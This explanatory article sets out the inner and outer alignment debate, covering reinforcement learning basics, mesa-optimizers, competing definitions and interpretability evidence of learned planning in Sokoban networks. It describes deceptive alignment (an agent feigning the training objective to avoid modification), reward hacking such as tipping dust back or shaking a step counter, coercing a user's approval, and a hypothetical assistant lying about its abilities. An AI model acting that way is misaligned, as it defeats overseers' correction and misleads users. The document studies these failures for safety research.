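# Inner and outer alignment: definitions based on the reward function and definitions based on a search over trained systems

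## Reward, value functions and training: the background

AI safety researchers use the terms *outer alignment* and *inner alignment* to distinguish two sources of mismatch between what designers want an AI system to try to do and what it tries to do after training. Outer alignment concerns whether the score used in training is high for the behaviour the designers had in mind. Inner alignment concerns what the system learns from that score. Most of the vocabulary for debating the two comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards.

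### States, actions and rewards

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes reinforcement learning as a family of methods for making sequences of decisions. An *agent*, the program that learns, interacts with an *environment*, which is everything outside it, such as a board game, a simulated kitchen or somebody's computer. At each step the agent is in some *state*, a description of the situation at that moment. It takes an *action*, the environment changes, and a new state follows. Real agents rarely observe the full state. A robot in a maze, for example, sees only one corridor, and many corridors look alike. Textbooks usually start by assuming that the agent does observe the full state.

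The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It can fix one action for each state or give probabilities over several.

The *reward function* scores what happens. In the simplest notation it is R(s, a), the score for taking action a in state s. It is often a few lines of code that return, for example, 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise, but it can also be a trained model. Murphy describes a project in the video game Minecraft where the goals were sentences such as "shear the sheep to obtain wool". A single frame of the game can't show whether the agent has done that, so the researchers trained a separate model on a large set of videos with text and used it to score how well the most recent frames matched the sentence.

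Textbooks are inconsistent about where they place the reward function. Murphy draws it inside the agent in one diagram but has the environment send out the reward in the standard formal definition. The placement makes no difference to the mathematics, but it can matter for alignment because a capable enough agent might gain access to a reward function that runs on its own hardware.

Agents do not, in general, learn to grab the largest immediate reward. The quantity that matters is the *return*, the sum of rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

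G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the current step, r₁ the reward for the next, and γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 adds about 0.86 to the return if it arrives after 15 steps and about 0.84 after 17, so the agent has a slight incentive to get it sooner. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. With γ = 1, a reward is worth the same whenever it arrives, so an agent that will eventually reach its goal has no reason to take a direct route. The designers choose both γ and the reward function, and a poor choice of either produces behaviour they did not want.

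The expected return from a state, if the agent follows policy π from there on, is the *value* of that state:

V(s) = E[G | the agent starts in s and follows π]

Value depends on the policy as well as the state. For example, a square next to the goal has zero value for an agent that always moves away from the goal.

"Value function" can mean the exact expected return, which is a mathematical fact about the environment and the policy, or the agent's learned estimate of that return. In arguments about alignment it nearly always means the estimate, also called the *critic*. This estimate is part of the agent and can be wrong. It is a forecast learned in training, and is easy to confuse with the reward function, which the designers supply to score events as they occur. *Survey on reinforcement learning for language processing* (2021) explicitly warns against confusing the two.

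### One training loop, with numbers

A simplified version of an example in Murphy has five squares in a column. The top square is a dead end and the bottom square is the goal, and entering either one ends the episode (one run of the task). The three squares between them are s1, s2 and s3, from top to bottom. The agent can move up or down. Entering the goal earns a reward of 1, and every other move earns 0. The discount factor is 0.9, and the value function starts at 0 everywhere.

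The agent is in state s. It acts, receives a reward r and lands in state s′. Then it computes the *temporal-difference error*:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is what the agent estimated before the move. The expression r + γV(s′) estimates the same thing one step later, when one step's worth of the forecast has turned into actual reward. The difference δ is positive if things went better than forecast and negative if they went worse. The update moves the old estimate towards the new one:

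V(s) ← V(s) + ηδ

The step size η (eta) sets how far. With η = 1 the new estimate simply replaces the old. Suppose the agent happens to start at s1 and walk straight down in each episode:

| Episode | The only non-zero error | V(s1) afterwards | V(s2) afterwards | V(s3) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s3 to goal: 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | s2 to s3: 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
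| 3 | s1 to s2: 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0 = 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

In a fourth episode along the same route, every error is zero, so the values don't change. The reward function has given reward only at the goal, but earlier squares on the route now have high values because reward follows them.

The same loop also updates the policy. In an *actor-critic* method (the policy is the actor), δ corrects the value function and also adjusts the policy, so that the action just taken becomes more probable in that state after a positive error and less probable after a negative one. Suppose that in episode five the agent reaches s3 and moves up instead of down. The reward is 0 and V(s2) is 0.9, so the error is 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19, and moving up from s3 becomes less likely. With η = 1, the same error also lowers V(s3) from 1 to 0.81. This overreaction to one bad move is one reason to use small steps in practice.

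In this kind of training, the reward function affects the policy only indirectly, through one of the three terms in δ. The other two terms are the agent's own estimates. Murphy notes that when the agent keeps a separate number for every state, these estimates converge to the correct values under suitable conditions. For methods that learn the best policy this way, those conditions include trying every action in every state repeatedly, which no agent can do in a large world.

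Larger problems need a function with adjustable weights, usually a neural network, that computes a value from the features of a state. An update for one state then also shifts the estimates for similar states. This lets the agent estimate values for states it has never visited, but it also introduces a new source of error. Baird's counterexample, which Murphy reproduces, is an extreme case. It has seven states and every reward is 0, so the correct value is 0 everywhere, and setting all eight weights to zero would represent this exactly. Yet when temporal-difference learning uses moves from a policy other than the one being evaluated, the weights grow without bound, a failure that the reward function does not cause.

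Some methods don't use a value function. REINFORCE, the oldest policy-gradient algorithm, adds up the rewards after each episode ends and uses the total to adjust the policy. An agent trained this way has a policy but no critic.

### Acting from a policy and acting from a plan

After training, a policy can run on its own, taking in a state and outputting an action. If there was a critic, it was used only for training, so the designers could delete it without changing the agent's behavior.

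Other agents plan using a *world model*, which predicts what state will follow from a given state and action. They use the model to compare courses of action before acting. In the simplest version Murphy describes, the agent considers every sequence of actions up to a fixed length. It scores each sequence by adding up the predicted rewards along the way and the value function's estimate for the state where the sequence ends. It then takes the first action of the best sequence, observes the result, and plans again. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that plays Go, chess and shogi, uses a more selective version of this search. A single neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who will win from a given position, and the search uses that estimate when it can't reach the end of the game. MuZero, its successor, also learns the world model, so even the rewards it adds up during planning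 are predictions.

A planner uses the value function to make each decision, not just as a training aid. Suppose a planner on square s2 looks one step ahead using the values from the table. Moving down scores 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and moving up scores 0.9 × 0.81 ≈ 0.73, so the planner moves down. If an error in training had left V(s1) at 1.5, moving up would score 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, and the planner would move up, away from the only reward in its world. The reward function would be unchanged and still correct, but the planner chooses using its learned estimates, and the reward function only scores what happens after the choice.

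Board games are a partial exception. The rules of chess are known exactly, so a search that reaches checkmate can use the true result instead of an estimate. Few tasks outside games allow this. An agent planning to start a company or run an experiment can't inspect the final outcome in advance, so nearly all of the plan's score has to come from learned parts.

### When learning stops, and when it doesn't

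The damage from the false 1.5 depends on whether the agent is still learning. If it is, with η = 1, the first move up from s2 makes things worse by spreading the error to s2, raising V(s2) to 1.35. Moving back down cuts V(s1) to about 1.22. After a second trip up and down, V(s1) is 0.98, so moving up from s2 scores 0.89, compared with 0.9 for moving down. The agent then heads for the goal, having made two unnecessary round trips. If learning has stopped, V(s1) stays at 1.5 and the agent moves between s1 and s2 forever, because the zero rewards it receives no longer change its value estimates.

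In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) mostly have in mind the frozen case, in which designers train a system and then deploy it with its weights fixed. They observe that once the system is deployed, its output no longer depends on the criterion that shaped it during training.

AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The technical alignment problem* (revised 2026), considers the other case. He describes future systems built somewhat like a brain, in which a value function evaluates each plan that comes up, a reward function supplies the ground truth, and learning continues for as long as the system runs. The value function starts out random and rewards keep correcting it, so there is never a finished product to compare with the score.

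The difference matters most under *distribution shift*, when the situations a system meets later differ from the ones it met in training. In a toy example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent learns to navigate mazes, with a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in the training mazes happens to be red. "Go to the door" and "go to the red thing" earn the same reward in all of those mazes, so nothing in the training data favours one over the other, and more training in red-door mazes would not change that. If the agent then meets a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, it may go to the door, or it may navigate skilfully to a red object.

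Real systems fail in comparable ways. Murphy mentions work in which human players beat superhuman Go programs by exploiting weaknesses left over from self-play training. The score in Go is unambiguous, since a player either wins or loses. The attacks presumably work because they lead to positions that the program almost never reached in self-play.

Continual learning helps with distribution shift, but the agent in the column had to make the bad move before the reward function could give any evidence against it. That is harmless when the move is a step in the wrong direction, but it can be harmful when the move is irreversible. A planner can also face distribution shift without any change in the outside world. Byrnes points out that an intelligent agent keeps coming up with plans unlike any it has considered before, and that its value function has to score them by their resemblance to old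 ones. The estimates are least reliable for the most original plans. That seems right, and it means such an agent faces distribution shift almost all the time.

A trained system can go wrong because the score was wrong. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, gives the example of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and then turned his food and daughter to gold too. Murphy describes a soccer-playing agent that gets a bonus for touching the ball and might learn to tap it repeatedly instead of playing the match. A system can also learn the wrong thing from a good score, like the maze agent that heads for red objects. Hardly anyone in the field disputes that both happen, but writers draw the line between them in two ways. Hubinger and colleagues ask whether a whole trained system pursues the same objective as the criterion by which training selected it. Byrnes asks whether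 the value function inside a single agent agrees with that agent's reward function.

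## Inner and outer alignment when training is a search over algorithms

Engineers train a neural network by choosing a score and a procedure, usually gradient descent, that repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to improve the score. Hubinger and colleagues describe this as a search over possible programs, in which each setting of the weights is a different program and training moves towards programs that score well. They call the procedure the *base optimizer*, the criterion it uses to select programs the *base objective*, and the resulting program the *learned algorithm*.

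They built this vocabulary because of one possibility: the learned algorithm might itself run a search, with a criterion of its own.

### What counts as an optimizer

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective function it explicitly represents. Gradient descent and chess programs that compare lines of play are both optimizers by this definition.

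A bottle cap is a product of optimization but not an optimizer. It reliably keeps water in the bottle, and its designer presumably rejected many worse shapes before choosing this one, but nothing inside the cap compares outcomes. The same is probably true of most image classifiers. Training reduced their error rate, but a network can label a photograph without searching for anything.

It follows that nobody can tell whether a system is an optimizer just by watching what it does. The definition concerns the algorithm inside.

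A learned algorithm that is an optimizer is a *mesa-optimizer*. Evan Hubinger, the paper's first author, explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that "mesa" is a Greek prefix and the opposite of "meta". A meta-optimizer, such as a system that tunes gradient descent, is one level above ordinary training, and a mesa-optimizer is one level below it. The term describes the whole network in terms of what it computes, not a small agent inside it.

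A mesa-optimizer's *mesa-objective* is the criterion it uses in its own search. Programmers choose the base objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever criterion training happened to find that led to good scores.

A system's *behavioural objective* is what it appears from the outside to be pursuing. Formally, it is the objective that would be recovered by perfect inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Every system has a behavioural objective. Even the bottle cap has one, which scores 1 for doing exactly what the cap does and 0 for anything else, but it is uninformative. The behavioural objective of a mesa-optimizer is likely to be more informative, because the system makes all its choices by one criterion, and an observer who identifies that criterion can predict what the system will do next.

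### Two gaps measured from the base objective

The *outer alignment problem* is to eliminate the gap between the base objective and what the programmers intend. The *inner alignment problem* is to eliminate the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. A system that runs no internal search has no mesa-objective, so it cannot have an inner alignment problem under these definitions, even if it behaves badly.

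For reinforcement learning, Hubinger and colleagues name the expected return as the usual base objective. The expected return scores a whole policy, while the reward function scores single events. They don't apply this distinction strictly, and they label the base objective "reward function" in their main example, where the difference hardly matters because the agent gets a single reward at the end.

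They summarize the relation between the two levels in two lines:

θ* = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)]

π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ stands for the network's weights and π_θ for the policy that a network with those weights follows. The first line describes training, which picks the weights whose policy does best on O_base. The second line describes the trained system, which picks the policy that does best on its own objective, O_mesa. O_mesa does not appear in the first line because training scores the policy without inspecting the objective that produced it. Two networks with different objectives but the same behaviour in training therefore get the same score.

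The second line assumes that the mesa-optimizer finds the best policy for its objective, which no real system does in a complicated world. The point about the first line doesn't depend on this assumption.

### The red-door maze

The maze example from the previous section shows the inner gap at its simplest. The two objectives are:

O_base = 1 if the agent has reached a door, 0 otherwise

O_alt = 1 if the agent has reached something red, 0 otherwise

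Suppose that the new maze has a blue door and a red chair.

| Maze | Where the agent ends up | O_base | O_alt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, red door | At the door | 1 | 1 |
| Training, red door | Nowhere in particular | 0 | 0 |
| New, blue door and red chair | At the door | 1 | 0 |
| New, blue door and red chair | At the chair | 0 | 1 |
| New, blue door and red chair | Nowhere in particular | 0 | 0 |

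The two columns of scores agree in every training maze and come apart in the new one.

Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer *robustly aligned* if its objective agrees with the base objective across different distributions of situations, and *pseudo-aligned* if the two agree on past training data but not on everything the system may encounter later. An agent that searches for routes to doors is robustly aligned, and one that searches for routes to red objects is pseudo-aligned. An agent that wanders aimlessly in the new maze has a different problem, because it has also lost its competence. Hubinger and colleagues worry more about the agent that competently finds its way to the chair.

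The table gives no information about the outer gap. Suppose the designers wanted the agent to leave the building, but some doors open onto cupboards. The agent then earns a reward of 1 for standing in a cupboard. This outer alignment failure would remain even if the agent pursued doors of every colour.

A second toy case from the same paper suggests that a richer training signal need not determine which objective the agent learns, because training can fail to use the information in the signal. Pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns on the lamp, and the base objective rewards lamp light. An agent that wants to press buttons and an agent that wants the lamp on will behave identically. The timing of the reward shows that it depends on the lamp rather than the button press, but a procedure that selects agents by their behaviour cannot favour one of these agents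 over the other.

### How a system with the wrong objective can score well

The paper's other examples are mostly cleaning robots. One robot's objective is the number of times it has swept a dusty floor. It cleans well in training, but if it gets the chance, it will tip the dust back onto the floor so that it can sweep again. Another robot's objective is to have dust in its vacuum cleaner, and it cleans well until it comes across the soil in a potted plant. Both have learned a proxy, an objective that correlated with a clean floor in training. Hubinger and colleagues expect proxies to be common because they save computation. A system that pursues a useful proxy directly doesn't have to work out why the proxy helps each time. They compare this to natural selection, which led people to like food instead of wanting to spread their genes.

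A network may also be too small to represent the base objective exactly, in which case the best it can learn is an approximation.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" uses the term *suboptimality alignment* for a system that behaves well because of a mistake. One example is a robot whose objective is to minimize the total amount of stuff in existence. It wrongly believes that the dirt it vacuums up ceases to exist, so it cleans diligently. If it later learns that the dirt still exists, it will stop cleaning, so making the robot better informed makes it less useful.

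A system could also score well because it understands its own training. In *deceptive alignment*, a mesa-optimizer has a different objective from the base objective, knows that a poor score will lead to changes in its weights, and acts as if it shared the base objective until that threat has passed. In the paper's toy example, an agent moves on a three-by-three grid. The base objective is to reach corner A, but the agent wants as many episodes as possible to end at corner B. Training covers the first two of five episodes, and a wrong move in training replaces the agent's objective with the base objective. The agent therefore reaches B only once if it heads there straight away, but three times if it goes to A during training. Hubinger and colleagues give three conditions for this behaviour: the agent's objective must extend beyond the next update to its weights, it must have some model of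 what training selects for, and it must expect the threat of modification to end. More varied training might correct the red-door agent, because that agent would eventually meet a blue door and lose reward. It is much less clear that more variety would correct an agent that already gives the right answer in every training episode for its own reasons.

### The definitions of November 2020

Researchers soon used the terms in conflicting ways, and in November 2020 Hubinger published a revised set of definitions:

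- *Impact alignment*: the agent does not take actions that people would judge to be bad, dangerous or catastrophic.
- *Intent alignment*: the optimal policy for the agent's behavioural objective is impact aligned. The agent may still make terrible mistakes, but what it appears to be after is acceptable.
- *Outer alignment*: a property of an objective function. Every model that performs optimally on that function, given perfect training and infinite data, is intent aligned.
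- *Objective robustness*: the optimal policy for the agent's behavioural objective does nothing bad by the standard of the base objective.
- *Capability robustness*: the agent performs well on its behavioural objective even in situations unlike those in training.
- *Inner alignment*: the optimal policy for a mesa-optimizer's mesa-objective does nothing bad by the standard of the base objective. The term applies to mesa-optimizers only.

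The definitions fit together in a chain of implications:

inner alignment → objective robustness

outer alignment and objective robustness → intent alignment

intent alignment and capability robustness → impact alignment

The first line holds because a mesa-optimizer's behaviour comes from its mesa-objective, so if the mesa-objective is acceptable by the standard of the base objective, the behavioural objective should be too. In the second line, objective robustness connects what the agent appears to pursue with the base objective, and outer alignment connects the base objective with what people want. The third line adds the competence to carry out good intentions in unfamiliar situations.

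None of the arrows can be reversed. For example, an agent with no internal search can be objective robust without being inner aligned, since inner alignment doesn't apply to it. Solving both outer and inner alignment is therefore only one way to get intent alignment. Doing so also isn't enough for safety, because an agent with good intentions can still make harmful mistakes.

The chain classifies failures in the maze fairly well, assuming that the designers wanted the agent to reach doors. The agent at the red chair lacks objective robustness, and it also lacks inner alignment if it got there by searching. An agent that heads for the blue door but gets lost because the new maze is larger lacks capability robustness.

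The definition of outer alignment changed most between 2019 and 2020. At first it meant that there was no gap between the base objective and the programmers' intentions. It then became a claim about what an objective would produce in an ideal limit, including infinite data, that no training run reaches. Readers asked what "infinite data" meant, since a model that memorized a finite training set would also score perfectly and might do anything elsewhere. Hubinger answered that the model must give the optimal output on every input it ever receives, both during training and after deployment. The data therefore includes the blue-door maze, so a model that goes to the red chair is not optimal, and its failure does not count against the reward for reaching doors. A reward for making paperclips is not outer aligned, because a perfect paperclip maximizer would be a disaster.

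Much of this depends on the behavioural objective, the weakest part of the structure. If inverse reinforcement learning treats everything an agent does as intended, every agent performs perfectly on its own behavioural objective, so no agent can lack capability robustness. The agent lost in the large maze, for example, would count as having the objective of getting lost there. If the method instead allows for mistakes, somebody has to decide which actions were mistakes and which reflected unusual preferences, and the definitions give no rule for deciding.

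Vanessa Kosoy, who researches mathematical theories of alignment, made a broader complaint in reply to Hubinger. She found the definitions confusing and thought they needed mathematical notation and at least one very simple model in which every term was precise. She was unsure what "perfect" inverse reinforcement learning would be, or how well an agent had to perform in unfamiliar situations to count as performing "well", given theorems that no learner does well in all possible worlds. Her test case was an AI researcher who means no harm and unwittingly builds a dangerous AI. The researcher is intent aligned but not impact aligned, so by the third implication the researcher must lack capability robustness, though Kosoy could not see in what sense.

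The complaint is fair, because nobody had defined the terms well enough to prove anything about them, even though the arrows connecting them look like logical implications. The arrows are more useful as a checklist for sorting failures than as a theorem about which systems are safe.

### The same term without an inner optimizer

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, uses "inner alignment" more broadly. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Rohin Shah on the State of AGI Safety Research in 2021* (2021), he describes an inner alignment failure in terms of behaviour, as an agent competently doing something other than what its designers wanted when circumstances change. He treats mesa-optimization as a separate claim about how the system works inside.

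One of Shah's examples is an assistant that schedules meetings by email. Its makers start with a language model and train it with human feedback until it does the job well. Then the email service adds polls in which people react with emojis to the times that suit them, and everybody switches to the polls. The assistant can use them, but all of its training rewarded it for arranging meetings by email. So it might lie and say it doesn't know how the new polls work, then ask to settle the time in the usual way. Shah claims only that nobody can rule this out. He classifies the failure the same way whether the assistant searches over possible replies or follows a large collection of habits.

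Shah's outer alignment failures come from wrong feedback, as when designers want an AI to tell them true things but reward it for repeating what credible-looking websites state. He mostly regards whether a given misalignment is outer or inner as "a somewhat confused question". It becomes clearer if one looks for training inputs where the designers gave the wrong feedback. If there are none, one can ask what feedback they would have given in the situation where the system failed. The answer is definite if a program computes the reward, but it may not be if the feedback comes from a human rater who has never seen anything like the situation.

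The maze example shows how the two uses differ. A small network that has learned to turn towards red pixels, and does no searching, goes to the chair in the blue-door maze. Shah would count this as an inner alignment failure. Under Hubinger's definitions, it is only a failure of objective robustness, even though someone watching could not distinguish it from an inner alignment failure.

Supporters of the narrow use reasonably worry that if inner alignment means good behaviour by the standard of the base objective, every failure of competence is an inner alignment failure, and the term is no longer about alignment. Shah avoids this by counting only competent pursuit of the wrong end as an inner alignment failure, but no sharp line separates an agent that skilfully does the wrong thing from one that is simply confused. Shortly before publishing the 2020 definitions, Hubinger remarked that the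 original paper should probably have kept "inner alignment" for the general problem and used something like "mesa-alignment" for the specific one. The definitions he then published still used the narrow sense.

The usage of "inner alignment" never settled. MIT's course outline *Week 3* defines it broadly as whether a model's goals match the objective it was trained on, and treats mesa-optimization as one way to fail. The physics teaching text *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains the problem through mesa-optimizers, and adds that they could arise in any flexible model trained by gradient descent, including one trained to predict the next word.

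The disagreement is partly about what powerful AI systems will be like. Shah thought it very unlikely that most of them would be optimizers in the 2019 sense. If he is right, a term that applies only to such optimizers won't cover most of the dangerous cases.

### Why training might produce a search

Hubinger and colleagues gave theoretical reasons to expect mesa-optimizers on some tasks. Search becomes useful when an agent keeps meeting situations that no fixed rule covers. In noughts and crosses, a search would add nothing because an agent can play perfectly by following a few fixed rules, so we shouldn't expect a mesa-optimizer there.

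Their toy model measures optimization in bits, where one bit halves the number of remaining options. Training has P bits to spend on an environment with N different versions, each of which needs its own policy. It can spend bits on tuning the system for particular versions, but then it has to divide them among all N. Or it can spend f(x) bits on building a search procedure that contributes x bits in whichever version the system finds itself. Each version then gets

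(P − f(x)) / N + x

and training favours the x that makes this total largest.

Suppose, for illustration, that P is 10,000 and f(x) is x², so each extra bit of search uses more of P than the last. The best x is then N/2, as long as f(x) doesn't exceed P. With 10 versions, search contributes 5 bits and tuning contributes 997.5, so the system is nearly all ready-made rules. With 100 versions, search contributes 50 bits and tuning 75. With 200, search contributes 100 bits and uses all of P, leaving nothing for tuning.

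The model exaggerates the effect by assuming that the versions have nothing in common. Real mazes and real conversations share a lot of structure, and a rule learned in one often carries over to others. The model also ignores whether gradient descent can find the search procedure at all. Part of a search algorithm may be useless on its own, in which case small improvements to the weights won't lead to a complete one. "Risks from Learned Optimization" acknowledges both limits. It also suggests that recurrent networks, which pass information from one step of computation to the next, might be more likely than others to learn to search.

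"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) gave no example of a network that had learned a dangerous search. It also expressed doubt that anyone could easily recognize a mesa-optimizer, since researchers could barely read the insides of networks and had no precise general definition of an optimizer. The best evidence since then comes from a puzzle game.

### A network that learned to plan

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a small walled grid until every box stands on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless move can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained an agent on 250 million moves of this game. The agent is *model-free*, meaning its designers gave it no world model or planning procedure. It has only a recurrent network of a type called DRC, which runs its three layers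 three times before each move. Earlier researchers had noticed that such agents play as if they planned ahead, and Bush and colleagues wanted to know whether they do.

For each square of the board, they looked for the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if ever, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if ever. They trained *linear probes*, which are very simple classifiers, to predict these directions from the network's internal activity. Each probe took input from a single square and had 160 parameters, too few to compute a plan itself. The probes did far better than similar probes given only the board. Together, the predictions for all the squares formed connected routes from boxes to targets before the agent had made the moves.

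The routes improved as the agent did more computation. The researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation. Over those rounds, the probes' readings predicted the agent's later actions steadily better.

A plan that can be read from the network might still play no part in choosing moves, so the researchers tested this by editing it. They designed levels with a short route and a long route. In 25 levels the routes were for walking to the boxes, and in another 25 they were for pushing a box to a target. Reflections and rotations turned these into 200 of each kind. Without edits, the agent takes the short route. The researchers altered the network's activity so that the squares on the short route read as "never" and the start of the long route read as the next direction to take. An edit succeeded if the agent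 solved the level by the long route. As a control, they made edits of similar size with random probes.

| Layer edited | Agent walks the long way | Random control | Agent pushes the box the long way | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that the stored routes guide the agent's moves. The evidence for how the agent builds those routes is weaker. Bush and colleagues looked at examples and saw the agent extend routes forwards from boxes and backwards from targets at the same time, and drop routes that turned out to be blocked, but they had not yet traced the mechanism.

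Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced much of it in another network of the same type. They found that 59 of its 96 channels (grids of internal activity, one value per square) store parts of the route. About half of the 59 each track movement in a single direction, with several channels for every direction, and the rest combine two or more directions. Wiping the memory of those 59 at each step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while wiping the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. To compare groups of equal size, they also wiped a random 37 of the route channels, which reduced it by 41.3%. They also found patterns in the weights that extend a route by one square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. An obstacle produces negative activity that spreads back along the route and erases it, and where two routes compete,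 the stronger one suppresses the weaker. The main patterns also appeared in four more networks that had started from different random weights. When the researchers multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, an agent trained only on 10-by-10 boards solved a 40-by-40 level.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that mesa-optimizers that act as agents exist, and that this network is one. They have a good case that the network searches. It builds candidate routes, discards bad ones and acts on what remains, although nobody programmed it to do this.

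The objective, which the 2019 definition requires the system to represent explicitly, is harder to identify. Activity in the route channels works somewhat like a learned value function, with targets as sources of positive values and obstacles as sources of negative ones. But the training reward also subtracted 0.1 for every step, and the route channels do not represent length. The agent usually takes the shorter route because routes grow at a limited speed and the shorter one connects first. The researchers used this to make it choose the longer of two routes. The agent's apparent objective therefore depends partly on its values and partly on the timing of its search. The difference from the training reward is harmless here, but it shows a difficulty with the inner gap, which Hubinger and colleagues define as a distance between two objectives. Even in this small and unusually well-understood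 network, the agent's own objective isn't a separate thing that anyone could write down and compare with the training reward.

Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, revisited the first experiment by giving a trained Sokoban network and the research question to a group of AI agents, without internet access or the published answers. The researchers had divided the original paper into 11 findings, and the agents recovered an average of 8.33 of them over three runs. They did well on the probes and less well on the edits, and they missed the two-directional search. The models behind these agents may have been trained on the 2025 paper, but memory alone is unlikely to explain the result, since much the same models recovered at most 19.2% of the findings in other research set-ups. The result modestly supports the original claims, though it isn't a fully independent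 check because Stephen Chung worked on both papers.

Sokoban suits this kind of learning because the board is a grid, the network's internal activity has the same grid layout, and a plan is a path across that grid. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a network of a different design and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent learns to plan in a generic environment.

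Chess offers some further evidence. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied the network of the chess program Leela, which can suggest a move without external search. He found that the network processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play, though how far it looks ahead varies greatly with the position. But *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes a chess network in which learned priors, habits about which moves are usually good, override what it finds by looking ahead.

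That fits poorly with the 2019 framework, which assumes that a mesa-optimizer's behaviour follows from its mesa-objective. If a network combines search with habit, a full description of the search's objective would predict only some of the network's moves. Taufeeque and colleagues regard it as unresolved whether the much larger models behind today's AI agents contain an internal search for a goal at all.

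## Inner and outer alignment when the reward function is the reference point

*My AGI Threat Model* (Byrnes, 2021) describes a future relative of MuZero that makes plans using a learned model of the world and picks the ones that a learned value function rates highly. Its programmers build this search in deliberately, so nobody has to look for a hidden one. The value function is a separate component of the program, so a definition of inner alignment can refer to it directly, without first settling whether the system contains an objective.

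### What the programmers write and what the agent learns

The programmers write the learning algorithms and the reward function. The learning algorithms then build a world model, a value function and a planner, which proposes courses of action. All three start from random weights and keep changing as long as the agent runs. Byrnes (2026), in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, describes the reward function as a slot in the source code where programmers can put whatever they want. The learning algorithms have no other source of motivation. He notes that if MuZero's reward function always returned 0, the program would produce random outputs forever.

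The reward function and the value function take different inputs. The reward function takes whatever the programmers connect to it. It might check whether someone is pressing a button, compare the agent's answers with a list of correct ones, or run camera footage through a classifier. The value function takes the concepts in the agent's world model, so it can assign a value to the idea that the universe is infinite, which no ordinary reward function could score. A pattern in the camera footage might also earn reward even though the agent has no concept of it and so can't plan to bring it about. Byrnes concludes that the two functions can't agree everywhere, which makes inner alignment in his sense a matter of degree.

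### One plan, from proposal to update

Suppose the agent solves maths problems and earns a reward of 1 for each correct answer. In an earlier conversation, it learned the idea of differentiating both sides of an equation. For a new problem, the planner proposes doing that and then solving for x. The world model predicts that this will lead to a simpler equation. The value function assigns the plan a value of 0.4 because the plan resembles other moves that have worked. The alternative of trying whole numbers one by one gets 0.2, so the agent drops it.

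The agent carries out the better plan and prints the correct answer, and the reward function returns 1. The agent's estimate of the plan's value was 0.4, which was 0.6 too low, so with a step size of 0.1 the estimate rises to 0.46. The increase goes to the concepts that were active in the agent's thinking, so "differentiate both sides" will now score a little higher in other problems too.

The reward function scored only the result and played no part in the choice between the two plans.

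Things that have never earned reward can also acquire value. If "inventing a better microscope" has a high value and the planner finds that a smaller laser would make it possible, "inventing a smaller laser" acquires a high value too. Byrnes thinks a capable agent needs this process to break large problems into parts, and it is one of his reasons for expecting the value function to keep learning after deployment. Because values can spread this way, designers can't list the agent's goals by reading the reward function.

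### The two comparisons

In the January 2026 revision of *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes defines the technical alignment problem as building an AI whose motivations are the ones its designers had in mind. The definition does not specify what those motivations should be. An AI that wants only to design a better solar cell, or one that wants to take over the world, is aligned if its designers intended it to have that motivation. He acknowledges that real intentions may be vague or even incoherent, but mostly sets that problem aside.

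In his usage, *outer alignment* means that the reward function matches the designer's intention. The reward should be higher when the agent does what the designer intended and lower when it doesn't.

*Inner alignment* is agreement between the reward function and the value function. When the planner proposes a plan, the value function's estimate should match the reward that the plan would actually bring. A plan can bring rewards at several points, so strictly the comparison is with the return:

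V(plan) ≈ E[G | the agent carries out the plan]

If both hold, the agent rates plans highly when they fit the designer's intention and poorly when they don't. Byrnes calls this intent alignment.

A proposal by reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton shows how the first comparison can fail. A user would type a goal such as "improve my fitness", and the system would build a reward function from measurements such as heart rate, sleep and step count, then adjust it using the user's feedback. Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, objects that an agent could raise its reward by attaching the step counter to a paint shaker. Including the user's satisfaction in the reward doesn't solve the problem, because a sufficiently capable agent could force the user to express satisfaction. Both failures could happen even if the value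 function predicted the reward perfectly.

Designers may also reward things they don't ultimately want. An agent might need a reward for satisfying its curiosity in order to learn well, but it could then pursue its curiosity and neglect everything else. Byrnes counts this as an outer alignment problem too.

### Wrong behaviour and wrong reasons

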